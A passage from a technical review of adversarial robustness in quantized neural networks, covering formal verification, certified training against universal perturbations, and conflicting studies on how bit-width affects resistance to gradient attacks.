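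The reverse happens with an input of 9/2, which belongs to the bottom class. With a budget of 2, the attacker can lower it to 5/2, which is enough to fool the one-bit and three-bit versions but not the two-bit version. Some attacks also fool only one of those two vulnerable versions. Lowering the input to 7/2 fools the one-bit version, whose threshold is 4, but not the three-bit version, whose threshold is 3.

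A single counterexample rules out a general law in either direction, but we can't tell from it how often such reversals occur. Giacobbe and colleagues built this network by hand, and its last step multiplies a rounding error of 1/8 by eight. In a trained network, many rounding errors partly cancel out.

### Turning a network into a logic problem

Giacobbe and colleagues needed a verifier for integer arithmetic to find out what happens in a trained network. Earlier tools such as Reluplex treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for a quantized version.

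The new method translates the question into a logical formula about strings of bits. The formula states that three things are true at once:

- the altered image is within ε of the original
- every unit in the network computes its output correctly from its inputs
- the network's answer for the altered image is wrong

For each unit, the formula describes exactly what the chip does. The chip multiplies integer weights by integer inputs, sums the products, shifts the sum to the right (dropping the last digits), adds a constant and clamps the result to the permitted range. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that make the whole formula true. Any such values define an attack, while a proof that none exist means the network is robust on that image.

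Changing the order of the additions made the solver much faster. A chip adds the products one after another, which for 784 inputs gives a chain of 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead added them in pairs, then added those sums in pairs, and so on, which gives a chain of ten additions. The total is the same because integer addition doesn't depend on the order if there is enough room for the result. For a 6-bit network, this reduced the median time per image from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. Every network above 6 bits exceeded the limit of 16 hours per image with the original order, but with the new order the median was 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits.

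### What happened from 6 to 10 bits

Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on MNIST, then rounded it. They checked 300 test images, 200 with a budget of one grey level and 100 with a budget of two. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, which left 244. The comparison attack is IFGSM, a many-step gradient attack like BIM.

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust only in real-valued version | Robust only in quantized version | Vulnerable, but missed by IFGSM |
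| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Real-valued | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – | 0% |

Robust accuracy never fell as bits were added, but individual images changed status in both directions. Some were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others were vulnerable at 7 bits and robust at 8. The 10-bit network has the same robust accuracy as the real-valued one only because one image became vulnerable and another became robust.

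The column after robust accuracy holds what Giacobbe and colleagues call false negatives. These are images for which one would have wrongly concluded, from a proof about the real-valued network, that the quantized one was safe. At 6 bits, 61 of the 244 images, a quarter, were false negatives. But robust accuracy appears to count an image as vulnerable if the network gets it wrong without any attack. On that reading, 74 images are vulnerable at 6 bits, and the network already misclassifies 65 of them, which leaves 9 that it gets wrong only under attack. So at least 52 of the 61 false negatives are ordinary mistakes caused by rounding, which a test on clean images would have revealed.

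The number of images misclassified only under attack is 9 at 6 bits, 13 at 7, 8 at 8, 7 at 9 and 10 at 10, compared with 8 for the real-valued network. These counts don't rise or fall steadily with bit-width, and they are too small to rank the bit-widths. Nearly all of the difference in robust accuracy between 6 and 10 bits comes from the difference in clean accuracy.

The same correction makes the gradient attack look less effective. IFGSM missed only 1.2% of all images at 6 bits, but that is three of the nine that needed an attack. It missed four of 13 at 7 bits, two of eight at 8 bits, two of seven at 9 bits and none at 10. Gradient masking is a likely cause. A researcher who relied on this attack would have overestimated the robustness of the coarser networks by at most four images.

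These budgets are far smaller than the 153 grey levels by which Shrestha and Großmann allowed their MNIST UAPs to change a pixel. A network that is safe against changes of one or two levels may fail completely against changes of 153. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a larger, convolutional network with 2,238 units. At 6 bits they proved it robust on 99% of the tested images, but from 7 bits up the solver ran out of time on every image.

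### From one image to a universal pattern

The example and the MNIST experiment both concern per-input attacks. Part of the result carries over to UAPs, because a proof that covers every perturbation within ε also covers every UAP within ε. For any set of images, therefore,

universal evasion rate ≤ 100% − certified accuracy.

The 8-bit MNIST network, for instance, has a robust accuracy of 88.9%, so no pattern that changes pixels by at most one grey level can make it misclassify more than 11.1% of those 244 images.

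The converse is false. With a large perturbation budget, per-input attacks can fool the three-weight linear classifier on every input, but no UAP fools it on more than half of them. Zero certified accuracy against per-input attacks therefore doesn't determine how well a network resists UAPs.

Reversals in per-input robustness therefore don't by themselves imply reversals for UAPs, but the small network can produce both. Adding 1 to two inputs of the top class, 3/2 and 7/4, gives 5/2 and 11/4, which are above 2 and below 3. This perturbation fools the two-bit version on both inputs, while no perturbation of up to 1 fools the one-bit or three-bit version on either. (The one-bit version has to store 7/4 as 3/2, which doesn't change the outcome.) So no general rule can order bit-widths by their resistance to UAPs either.

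The exact method could in principle check UAPs directly. Giacobbe and colleagues put two copies of a network that predicts students' maths scores into a single formula, to find how far its predictions could differ for two students who were identical except for gender. The largest difference was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at 9 and 10, so this property did change steadily with precision. For a UAP, the formula would need one copy of the network per image, all with the same δ. Checking a single image already takes several hours, so this would be practical only for very small networks.

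### Faster proofs for quantized networks

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, while verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The result may overstate the difficulty in practice, because the proof uses numbers whose length in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem. At a fixed bit-width such as 8, one run of the network is enough to check a proposed attack, so the search for an attack remains in NP.

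They also made the solver much faster. Before calling it, they compute a range for every unit's value. For example, if a unit's value must lie between 3 and 40, the formula can omit the case where it is negative. They store each value in as few bits as its range allows and reuse the results of repeated multiplications. On a 6-bit MNIST network, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, counting only images on which the solver finished. With a budget of four grey levels, it finished 54 of 97 images instead of one. Most of the gain came from dropping impossible cases. Across all budgets, the solver finished 318 of 391 images with that step and 88 without it.

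In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) train the network so that its robustness is easy to prove. They replace each value in the network with an interval that contains every value an attacker could change it to. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 5 and 3, and the attacker can move each input by 1. The sum is 7 and can move by 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so it lies between 4 and 10. If the chip then divides by 4 and rounds down, the output lies between 1 and 2. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the interval stays valid when both ends are rounded.

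The network is guaranteed to be robust on an image if the true class's lowest possible score at the last layer is higher than every other class's highest possible score. Training adjusts the weights to make this true for as many images as possible, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step.

If the intervals are too wide for a proof, the verifier runs a gradient attack. If the attack fails, it splits the set of allowed images in two and tries again on each half. Since a quantized image has only finitely many neighbours, this must eventually end in a proof or an attack, so the method is complete. But it can take a very long time, and Lechner and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds per image. Within that limit, splitting hardly helped, and nearly all the improvement came from the training. On MNIST with a budget of four levels, splitting reduced the share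 of undecided images from 3.51% to 3.47%.

These are the certified accuracies of their 8-bit networks. (Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing. Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps weights small.)

| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 1 | Certified, ε = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong weight decay | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
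| CIFAR-10, weak weight decay | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Lechner and colleagues don't discuss UAPs, but their MNIST result gives a guarantee against them. No UAP with a budget of four grey levels can make their 8-bit network misclassify more than 4.4% of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST the limit is 40.2%, including the 13.7% of images misclassified without any perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most experiments with UAPs on quantized networks, the method certifies only networks that are too inaccurate to be of much use. Lechner and colleagues trace this to the limited range of quantized values. The ends of the intervals hit the top and bottom of that range, where the clamp makes the gradient zero, and training stalls. A certified accuracy of 0% for a network with 83.1% clean accuracy means the intervals were too wide to prove that any image was safe from attack. It doesn't show that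 an attacker could fool the network on every image.

They also prove a modest theoretical result in favour of quantization. For any finite set of one-dimensional inputs at least 2ε apart, some quantized network is robust on all of them. Networks with continuous activation functions can't always match this, because their output can't jump between neighbouring inputs. The result doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, or that any bit-width is safer than another.

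### Certificates for a shared perturbation

A per-input certificate is needlessly pessimistic about UAPs because it allows a different perturbation for each image. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificate that requires a single perturbation δ for all images.

They start from the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the score of another class. For each image and each wrong class, they compute a linear function of δ that the margin can never fall below. Suppose δ is a single number between −0.1 and 0.1, and the bounds for two images are

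margin of image 1 ≥ 0.3 + 4δ, margin of image 2 ≥ 0.3 − 4δ.

If the attacker can choose δ separately for each image, δ = −0.1 lowers the first bound to −0.1 and δ = +0.1 lowers the second to −0.1, so neither image gets a certificate. But no single δ makes both bounds negative. For example, when the first is −0.1, the second is 0.7. Every universal perturbation therefore leaves at least one of the two images safe, and the certified accuracy is 50% instead of 0%.

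With many images and classes, an integer-programming solver finds the δ that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds. The number of yes-or-no variables depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network, which keeps the problem manageable. Here are some results, averaged over three runs with 100 images each:

| Network | ε | Certified, separate perturbations | Certified, one shared perturbation |
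| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, four layers | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, large | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

(Both CIFAR-10 networks had adversarial training, because ordinary ones are too vulnerable to certify.)

The shared perturbation helps most on the two smaller MNIST networks. Where the linear bounds are too loose, it doesn't help at all.

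A UAP has to work on new images too, so Zeng and colleagues also derive a statistical guarantee. From 1,000 images, they conclude with at least 90% confidence that the four-layer MNIST network classifies more than 84.73% of all such images correctly under any universal perturbation with ε = 6/255. More images help because the sampling error shrinks and the attacker's single pattern has to fool more images at once.

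Later work tightened these bounds and used them in training. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) computes linear bounds for several images jointly, which improved certified accuracy under UAPs by up to 16.5% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10.

In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) train networks for such certificates. A perturbation that fools only one image is harmless as a UAP, so they penalize only perturbations that could fool at least two. In each batch, they compute an adversarial perturbation for every image, add it to all the other images, and train the network to be certifiably correct in a small box around each result. They don't add it to the image it was computed for, because defending an image against its own worst perturbation lowers clean accuracy the most.

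On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the network reached 63.1% clean accuracy, about ten points more than the best per-input methods. Its certified accuracy under UAPs was 39.9%, slightly below the 41.6% of the best per-input method. A network trained with Shafahi and colleagues' uncertified method had a certified accuracy of 0.87%. Xu and Singh certify five images at a time and average the results, which understates the true figure because the attacker gets a new pattern for every five images.

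The bounds from Zeng and colleagues and from Xu and Singh apply only to real-valued networks, and Giacobbe and colleagues' example shows why such bounds may fail after rounding. A linear bound could account for rounding, though, by using two parallel lines that enclose the quantizer's staircase. Such lines exist because, for values inside the range, the staircase never strays from a straight line by more than half the gap between levels. The strip between the lines is narrow at 8 bits but at least 64 times as wide at 2 bits, where the bounds would probably be too loose after a few layers to certify anything.

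### Guaranteeing the same answer as full precision

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) uses parallel lines of this kind to compute the highest confidence a quantized network can have, on any possible input, while disagreeing with its full-precision version. If the quantized network's confidence on an input is above that maximum, its answer is certain to match. Otherwise the system tries networks with more bits until one gives an answer that is certain to match.

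In tests on MNIST, tabular data and ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, this system guaranteed the full-precision answer on every input while reducing computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. The guarantee covers images with a UAP, so a UAP fools this system exactly when it fools the full-precision network, and quantization doesn't change the level of protection. An attacker might still increase the computation by pushing inputs into the region where the system has to use more bits.

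A proof also has to describe the arithmetic the device actually performs. Henzinger and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who exploited tiny rounding differences to fool a floating-point network even though a verifier had proved its real-valued version robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the problems of verifying deployed networks. Integer networks have an advantage because their sums don't depend on the order of addition, but the proof must still use the device's rounding rules. Rehman and Shafique's simulation of 8-bit arithmetic did not always match the physical device, so a proof about that simulation would not have covered the device.

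## Why do studies of quantization and robustness disagree?

Studies of quantization disagree mainly because they use attacks of different strengths and train their networks in different ways. Networks with 2 to 4 bits often withstand attacks better than full-precision ones when the attacker can change each colour value by only a few levels or takes only one gradient step. At the usual budget of 8 levels, a good attack reduces the accuracy of both to almost zero. If the networks were trained on attacked images, both keep an accuracy of about 47%, and the number of bits again matters little. Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each input.

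### The evidence for a benefit

A large test in favour of low precision uses ImageNet. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, started from one full-precision ResNet-18 and quantized it with three methods. They attacked each image with FGSM, with three versions of PGD that measure the size of a perturbation differently, and with AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines gradient attacks with a random search. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all five:

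| Bits | DoReFa-Net | PACT | LSQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.55% | did not converge | 3.73% |
| 4 | 2.86% | 4.03% | 1.78% |
| 6 | 1.11% | 1.94% | 1.49% |
| 8 | 1.49% | 1.50% | 1.36% |

The full-precision network scored 1.30%. (PACT learns during training where to clip the activations, and LSQ learns the gap between levels.)

The 2-bit DoReFa-Net network has lower clean accuracy than the full-precision network (62.3% compared with 71.1%), so clean accuracy can't explain its gain in robustness. The attacks fooled the 2-bit network on about 91% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about 98% for the full-precision network. These attack results are for the smallest of three perturbation budgets, and worst-case accuracy was zero at the other two. The quantizer also matters about as much as the number of bits, since PACT at 4 bits beats LSQ at 2. LSQ did well under FGSM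 and PGD but poorly under AutoAttack, so a test without AutoAttack would have overstated its benefit.

Guesmi and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they ran PGD against ResNet-56, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at 2 to 32 bits. With ε between 0.01 and 0.02 (2.6 to 5.1 colour steps), the full-precision networks lost the most accuracy, and the 2- and 4-bit networks did slightly better than the 8-bit ones. At 0.04 (10 steps), hardly any accuracy remained at any bit-width. They suspect that the straight-through estimator gave the attack misleading gradients. However, they describe the experiment as a test of transfer between bit-widths, which may provide a simpler explanation. If they made the perturbations at full precision, only the full-precision networks faced a white-box attack, and that alone would make them do worst.

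Shrestha and Großmann also report a benefit in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*. Besides UAPs, they ran four per-input attacks on their DoReFa-Net networks, each on the network it was computed for. Here are the results for three of them, with FGSM budgets of 0.25 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10:

| Bits | MNIST, accuracy under FGSM | CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM | CIFAR-10, length of Carlini-Wagner perturbation | CIFAR-10, length of Boundary Attack perturbation |
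| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84.5% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 20.6% | 0.36 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 71.5% | 29.2% | 0.25 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 67.8% | 29.9% | 0.16 | 2.90 |
| 12 | 49.3% | 30.8% | 0.10 | 3.13 |
| 16 | 48.0% | 36.7% | 0.11 | 2.80 |
| Full precision | 33.7% | 11.9% | 0.11 | 2.39 |

Under FGSM, accuracy on MNIST rises as the bits fall. On CIFAR-10 it falls, although every quantized network still beats the full-precision one.

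The Carlini-Wagner lengths are better evidence for a benefit from quantization. This attack fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on practically every image, but it needed a perturbation more than seven times as long at 1 bit as at full precision. Part of that difference may come from how Shrestha and Großmann set up the attack. It had to raise a wrong class's logit 5 above the correct class's, which takes a larger perturbation when a network's logits lie close together, even if its decision boundary is just as near. The attack also took only 25 steps, guided by the straight-through estimator. Even the 1-bit length, 0.82, is less than half the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8 colour steps.

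The Boundary Attack's perturbations were 9% to 31% longer on the quantized networks than at full precision, with no consistent trend across bit-widths. All its perturbations are several times longer than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so it stopped far from the nearest boundary. On the 1-bit MNIST network, its images were still badly distorted after 1,000 rounds, while at full precision they were much cleaner after 200. For 6% to 9% of images, its final result on the 1-bit networks was something no person could recognize. Shrestha and Großmann left those images out of the averages, which makes the 1-bit networks look easier to fool than they were. They conclude that these networks are insensitive to small changes, but a search that got stuck would produce the same results.

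### A network that attacks hardly touched

Ayaz, Zakariyya and colleagues (2023) report the most striking figures in *Improving Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks with Deeply Quantized Neural Networks*. Their network for microcontrollers has ternary weights, and its training rounds a growing random share of them, potentially reaching all of them. On CIFAR-10, it classified 80.6% of clean images correctly, 80.8% under FGSM and PGD, and 73.6% under the Square Attack. The accuracy of a benchmark network for small devices fell from 85.0% on clean images to about 65% under each attack.

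Ayaz and colleagues limited the FGSM and PGD attacks to a budget of 0.6 in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels. Their greyscale images had 1,024 pixels, so the average change per pixel was at most 0.0006, or 0.15 colour steps. Changing every pixel by 8 steps would take more than fifty times that budget. They also attacked only 100 CIFAR-10 images, so accuracy can easily shift by 4 points by chance.

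The Square Attack has the opposite problem. Its budget was 0.6 in the L-infinity norm, enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the network's true accuracy at this budget can't be much above 10%. The reported accuracy was 73.6%, so the attack failed.

In a further test on 10,000 images, Ayaz and colleagues ran PGD with budgets of 8, 16 and 32 colour levels, but with only seven iterations of 2 levels each. Unless the attack starts from a random point, it can change a value by at most 14 levels, so the budgets of 16 and 32 both act as a budget of 14.

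The paper's full-precision network isn't a useful comparison either. It classified only 52.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, 28 percentage points fewer than the ternary network. Quantization doesn't normally improve accuracy that much, so something probably went wrong in training the full-precision network.

They also offer a proof that their training software, QKeras, includes Jacobian regularization, a penalty on how steeply a network's outputs respond to its inputs. The proof relies on training computing each layer's slopes, but this happens in every network trained by gradient descent. A penalty would have to add the size of those slopes to the loss.

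### Distant boundaries or a weak attack

A benefit that appears at small budgets and vanishes at larger ones could mean either that the quantized network's decision boundaries lie farther from the images or that the attack pushes in a poor direction. Suppose an attacker needs at least 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 colour steps to fool a network on five images. With a budget of 2, the best attack fools it on four of them. An attack with 40% of the effect needs 2.5 times the budget, so it succeeds only on the first image, and accuracy appears to be 80% instead of 20%. With a budget of 8, both attacks succeed on all five. The best attack would give the same accuracies as the weaker one, 80% and 0%, on a network whose boundaries were 2.5 times as far away.

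Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, traced most of the benefit to the activations. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of one colour step. Quantizing only the activations from full precision to 2 bits raised adversarial accuracy by 33.5 points, compared with 7.3 points for quantizing only the weights. Both explanations predict this result, because rounding the activations can remove a small perturbation and can also hide the gradient.

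Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to guard against misleading gradients. Only its random search works without gradients, though they call AutoAttack a black-box attack. The other attacks in the suite have to use the same substitute gradients as PGD.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because they don't rely on gradients. Giacobbe and colleagues used them on MNIST, with perturbations of at most one or two grey levels, and found no steady trend from 6 to 10 bits in the number of images misclassified only under attack. But those proofs stop at 6 bits, while the gains in the ImageNet test are at 4 bits and below. Quantization to 2 to 4 bits could therefore still give a modest real benefit against very small changes.

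Xiao and colleagues found that quantization made networks less accurate on images with accidental disturbances, which counts against the idea that rounding acts as a general filter. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and noise, and average accuracy was 23.3% for the 2-bit DoReFa-Net network, compared with 32.8% at full precision. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, did the most harm. These corruptions are much larger than one colour step, so the results don't rule out that rounding filters out very small disturbances.

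### One gradient step

Yu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks that can run at several bit-widths. The device stores one set of weights and drops their last bits when it needs to save power. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate network for each bit-width, then attacked both kinds with FGSM at ε = 0.007, or 1.8 colour steps. Here is the accuracy that remained:

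| | 1-bit | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate networks | 75.1% | 72.8% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Shared weights | 75.7% | 74.9% | 72.9% | 73.3% | 75.4% |

For the separate networks, each reduction in bits raises accuracy, for a total gain of 5.1 points. This doesn't show that the 1-bit network is more robust, because FGSM can't correct a bad first direction, while an attack with many small steps can.

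Under FGSM, Bernhard and colleagues' 2- and 4-bit networks beat the full-precision network by six or seven points, a larger advantage than Yu and colleagues found at 1 bit, but they lost all of it under a many-step attack.

The network with shared weights gives another reason for doubt, since it is about equally accurate at 1 and 32 bits. Training at several precisions at once raised the 32-bit accuracy by 5.4 points but the 1-bit accuracy by only 0.6. Training alone therefore gave the full-precision network the same advantage as the 1-bit network, without rounding anything when it ran.

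These results show no obvious gradient masking. When Yu and colleagues made the perturbations at 32 bits and ran the shared-weight network at 1 bit, its accuracy was still 82.0%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be without gradient masking. But both attacks took only one step, so the comparison can't show how much a longer attack would reduce accuracy.

Perturbations also transferred well between settings with the same weights. Those made at 8 bits left 74.3% accuracy at 4 bits, close to the white-box figure of 72.9%. This supports the idea that much of the poor transfer in other studies comes from training each network separately.

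### Robust training, and when it happens

According to Li and colleagues, conflicting findings arise because some studies use adversarial training and others don't, and because those that do use it at different stages. They tested the combinations on ResNet-20, with PGD at the usual 8 colour steps. "Robust" here means that the full-precision network had already undergone adversarial training:

| Procedure | 4-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | Full precision |
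| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network, rounded after training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust network, rounded after training | 47.8% | 47.7% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Robust network, then ordinary training with rounding | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random start, adversarial training with rounding | 45.8% | 46.5% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training with rounding | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.9% | 41.3% |
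| Robust network, adversarial training with rounding | 48.5% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 46.3% |

Researchers who round a robust network after training will conclude that quantization preserves robustness, but those who keep training it on ordinary images as they round it will conclude that quantization destroys it. The full-precision network also loses its robustness when it is trained further on ordinary images, so the loss comes from training on those images.

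With the same procedure, the number of bits usually changes the result by one or two points. The exception is adversarial training that starts from an ordinary network. There the 4-bit version scores highest, but its clean accuracy is only 65.0%, and the 6- and 8-bit versions do worse than full precision. This pattern looks more like unstable training than an effect of rounding.

Li and colleagues' written conclusions don't always match their numbers. For example, they state that rounding a robust network to fewer bits lowers its robustness, but in their results it rises slightly, from 46.4% to 47.8%. A difference this small is weak evidence that bit-width affects robustness in either direction.

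*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports that the ranking reversed after adversarial training. With ordinary training, the network with quantization-aware training had 52.6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03, compared with 3.2% for the full-precision network. With adversarial training, the full-precision network had 74.5%, compared with 68.6% for the network with quantization-aware training and 62.9% for one quantized after training.

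Both high figures are suspicious. At almost the same budget, Li and colleagues measured close to 0% for ordinary quantized networks and 46.4% for their robust full-precision one. The high figures would make sense if the perturbations were made on the ordinary full-precision network and transferred to all the others, because they would then do less damage to a retrained network and hardly affect networks with adversarial training. In that case, the two rankings would mostly reflect the source of the perturbations and the clean accuracies.

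Compression can also weaken a defence. In *Mind Your Boundaries*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) add different noise to the weights on each device, so that an attack computed on one device fails on the others. The defence stopped 68.7% of such attacks on average, but 59.6% after compression.

### Clean accuracy and the choice of images

Differences in clean accuracy can bias a comparison in either direction. They make low precision look worse if the measure counts all errors, as in most of the results of Giacobbe and colleagues. The size of the difference depends on the architecture. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) quantized four small vision transformers after training. The networks held up fairly well at 8 and 6 bits but lost 12 to 17 points of clean accuracy at 4 bits. A measure that counts all errors would include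 this loss in the damage from an attack.

Counting only images that the network first got right removes this problem, but it can create another one. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 100 images before and after blurring. Blur lowered the 4-bit version's accuracy from 100% to 97% and left the 16-bit version's at 97%, which the researchers take as a sign that quantization hurts. But the two versions did equally well on the blurred images. The 4-bit version started at 100% because the researchers had chosen images it answered correctly without blur, so its accuracy could only stay level or fall.

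### What the papers say about each other

Some of the disagreement comes from how papers cite earlier work. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary activation quantization made networks easier to attack, and they proposed a training method to prevent it. Ayaz and colleagues nevertheless cite Lin's study for the claim that quantization gives some robustness, and Li and colleagues at one point list it among the studies in which fewer bits improved robustness.

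A more serious case involves UAPs. Matachana and colleagues found that full-precision UAPs did more damage to quantized CIFAR-10 networks than UAPs made on those networks. But Shrestha and Großmann cite them as having found that perturbations made at full precision stopped working on quantized networks.

### The studies side by side

All of these are per-input results. Budgets are in colour steps out of 255.

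| Study | Bits | Attack and budget | Effect of fewer bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2–8 | Five attacks, smallest budget | Helps at 2 and 4 bits |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2–8 | Five attacks, larger budgets | None, all at 0% |
| Guesmi and colleagues | 2–8 | PGD, 2.6–5.1 | Helps |
| Guesmi and colleagues | 2–8 | PGD, 10 | None, all near 0% |
| Li and colleagues, ordinary training | 2, activations only | PGD, 1 | Helps |
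| Li and colleagues, ordinary training | 2–8 | PGD, 8 | None, all near 0% |
| Li and colleagues, robust training | 4–8 | PGD, 8 | Usually 1–2 points either way |
| Yu and colleagues, separate networks | 1–8 | FGSM, 1.8 | Helps |
| Shrestha and Großmann, MNIST | 1–16 | FGSM, 64 | Helps |
| Shrestha and Großmann, CIFAR-10 | 1–16 | FGSM, 13 | Hurts, but all beat full precision |
| Lin and colleagues | 1–5 | FGSM, 8 | Hurts |
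| Gorsline and colleagues | 1–10, weights only | FGSM, up to 128 | Hurts under weak attacks, helps under strong ones |
| Bernhard and colleagues | 2–4 | Many gradient steps, 7.65 | None |
| Gupta and Ajanthan | 1 | PGD with scaled logits, 8 | None, all near 0% |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 6–10 | Exact proof, 1–2 | No steady trend beyond clean errors |

Low precision sometimes improves robustness to FGSM and sometimes reduces it. Results are more consistent with many-step attacks, where any benefit appears at small budgets and is gone by a budget of about 8 steps. The three studies that found no benefit at about that budget with ordinary training used different quantizers and architectures, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of either.

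### Transformers and language models

Tests of quantized transformers have mostly used patches, blur or changes to text rather than a strong suite of small-perturbation attacks. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, the success rate of LAVAN patches on the vision transformer DeiT-B fell from 93.6% to 64.8% after rounding to 8 bits. With a different method of choosing the quantizer's range, it fell from 90.1% to 61.5%. The range doesn't affect the full-precision network, so the two starting figures should be equal, and differences of three or four points between runs therefore mean little here. The drops of about 29 points are far larger, but they probably measure how well patches transfer to the 8-bit network rather than how well it would resist a patch made for it.

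*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) altered the prompts given to 12 language models that write code. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally became more robust after quantization, while LLaMA-8B and StarCoder-7B were more robust before it. Results on accidental changes are also mixed. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* found that quantization made some vision-language models more resistant to noise but worse at handling new kinds of data and more reliant on misleading cues.

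### From per-input results to universal perturbations

The result for robust training carries over best to UAPs. Li and colleagues rounded an adversarially trained network to 4 bits. If PGD is close to the best per-input attack on that network, no UAP with a budget of 8 steps can make it misclassify much more than 52% of images. This limit is an estimate, because a stronger per-input attack might lower the accuracy further.

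The benefit at small budgets carries over less well to UAPs, which usually have budgets of 8 to 10 colour steps, where the per-input benefit has disappeared. Low precision could still help against UAPs of this size. When a per-input attack reduces every network's accuracy to zero, we can't tell which one is harder to fool. A UAP of the same size is weaker and leaves some images correctly classified, so a difference may appear. The best evidence against a large benefit therefore comes from tests of UAPs themselves. The pruned network's UAP fooled the 2- to 4-bit networks of Matachana and colleagues on 77% to 79% of images.

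Bit-widths may rank in the same order under two attacks because the attacks share a weakness. Shrestha and Großmann ran FGSM and UAPs on the same networks. On MNIST, all seven precisions ranked in the same order under both attacks, and on CIFAR-10 the orders agree from 1 to 12 bits. But Shrestha and Großmann built their UAPs from FGSM steps, so anything that weakens FGSM on a particular network, including a misleading gradient, can weaken the UAP too. The agreement between the two attacks is therefore not independent evidence that the ranking reflects how robust the networks are.

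## What does make a quantized network harder to attack?

Training makes the largest difference. A network trained on images carrying a UAP can keep nearly all of its accuracy against a newly computed one. Penalising how much each layer stretches its input can also remove the extra weakness caused by rounding activations. Combining several bit-widths mostly gives the attacker more work. However, the best results against UAPs come from full-precision networks, while researchers tested the defences designed for quantized networks on per-input attacks or patches.

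### Training against a universal pattern

Adversarial training normally computes a fresh perturbation for every training image. Shafahi and colleagues use one shared δ instead, and look for the weights w that do best against the worst such pattern:

minimize over w the maximum over δ of (1/N) Σ loss(w, xᵢ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Earlier researchers recomputed the UAP in many steps after each change to the weights, which was too slow for large datasets. Shafahi and colleagues keep the old pattern and improve it a little with each batch:

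1. Add the current δ to every image in the batch and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to δ, using the new weights.
3. Move each entry of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the budget.

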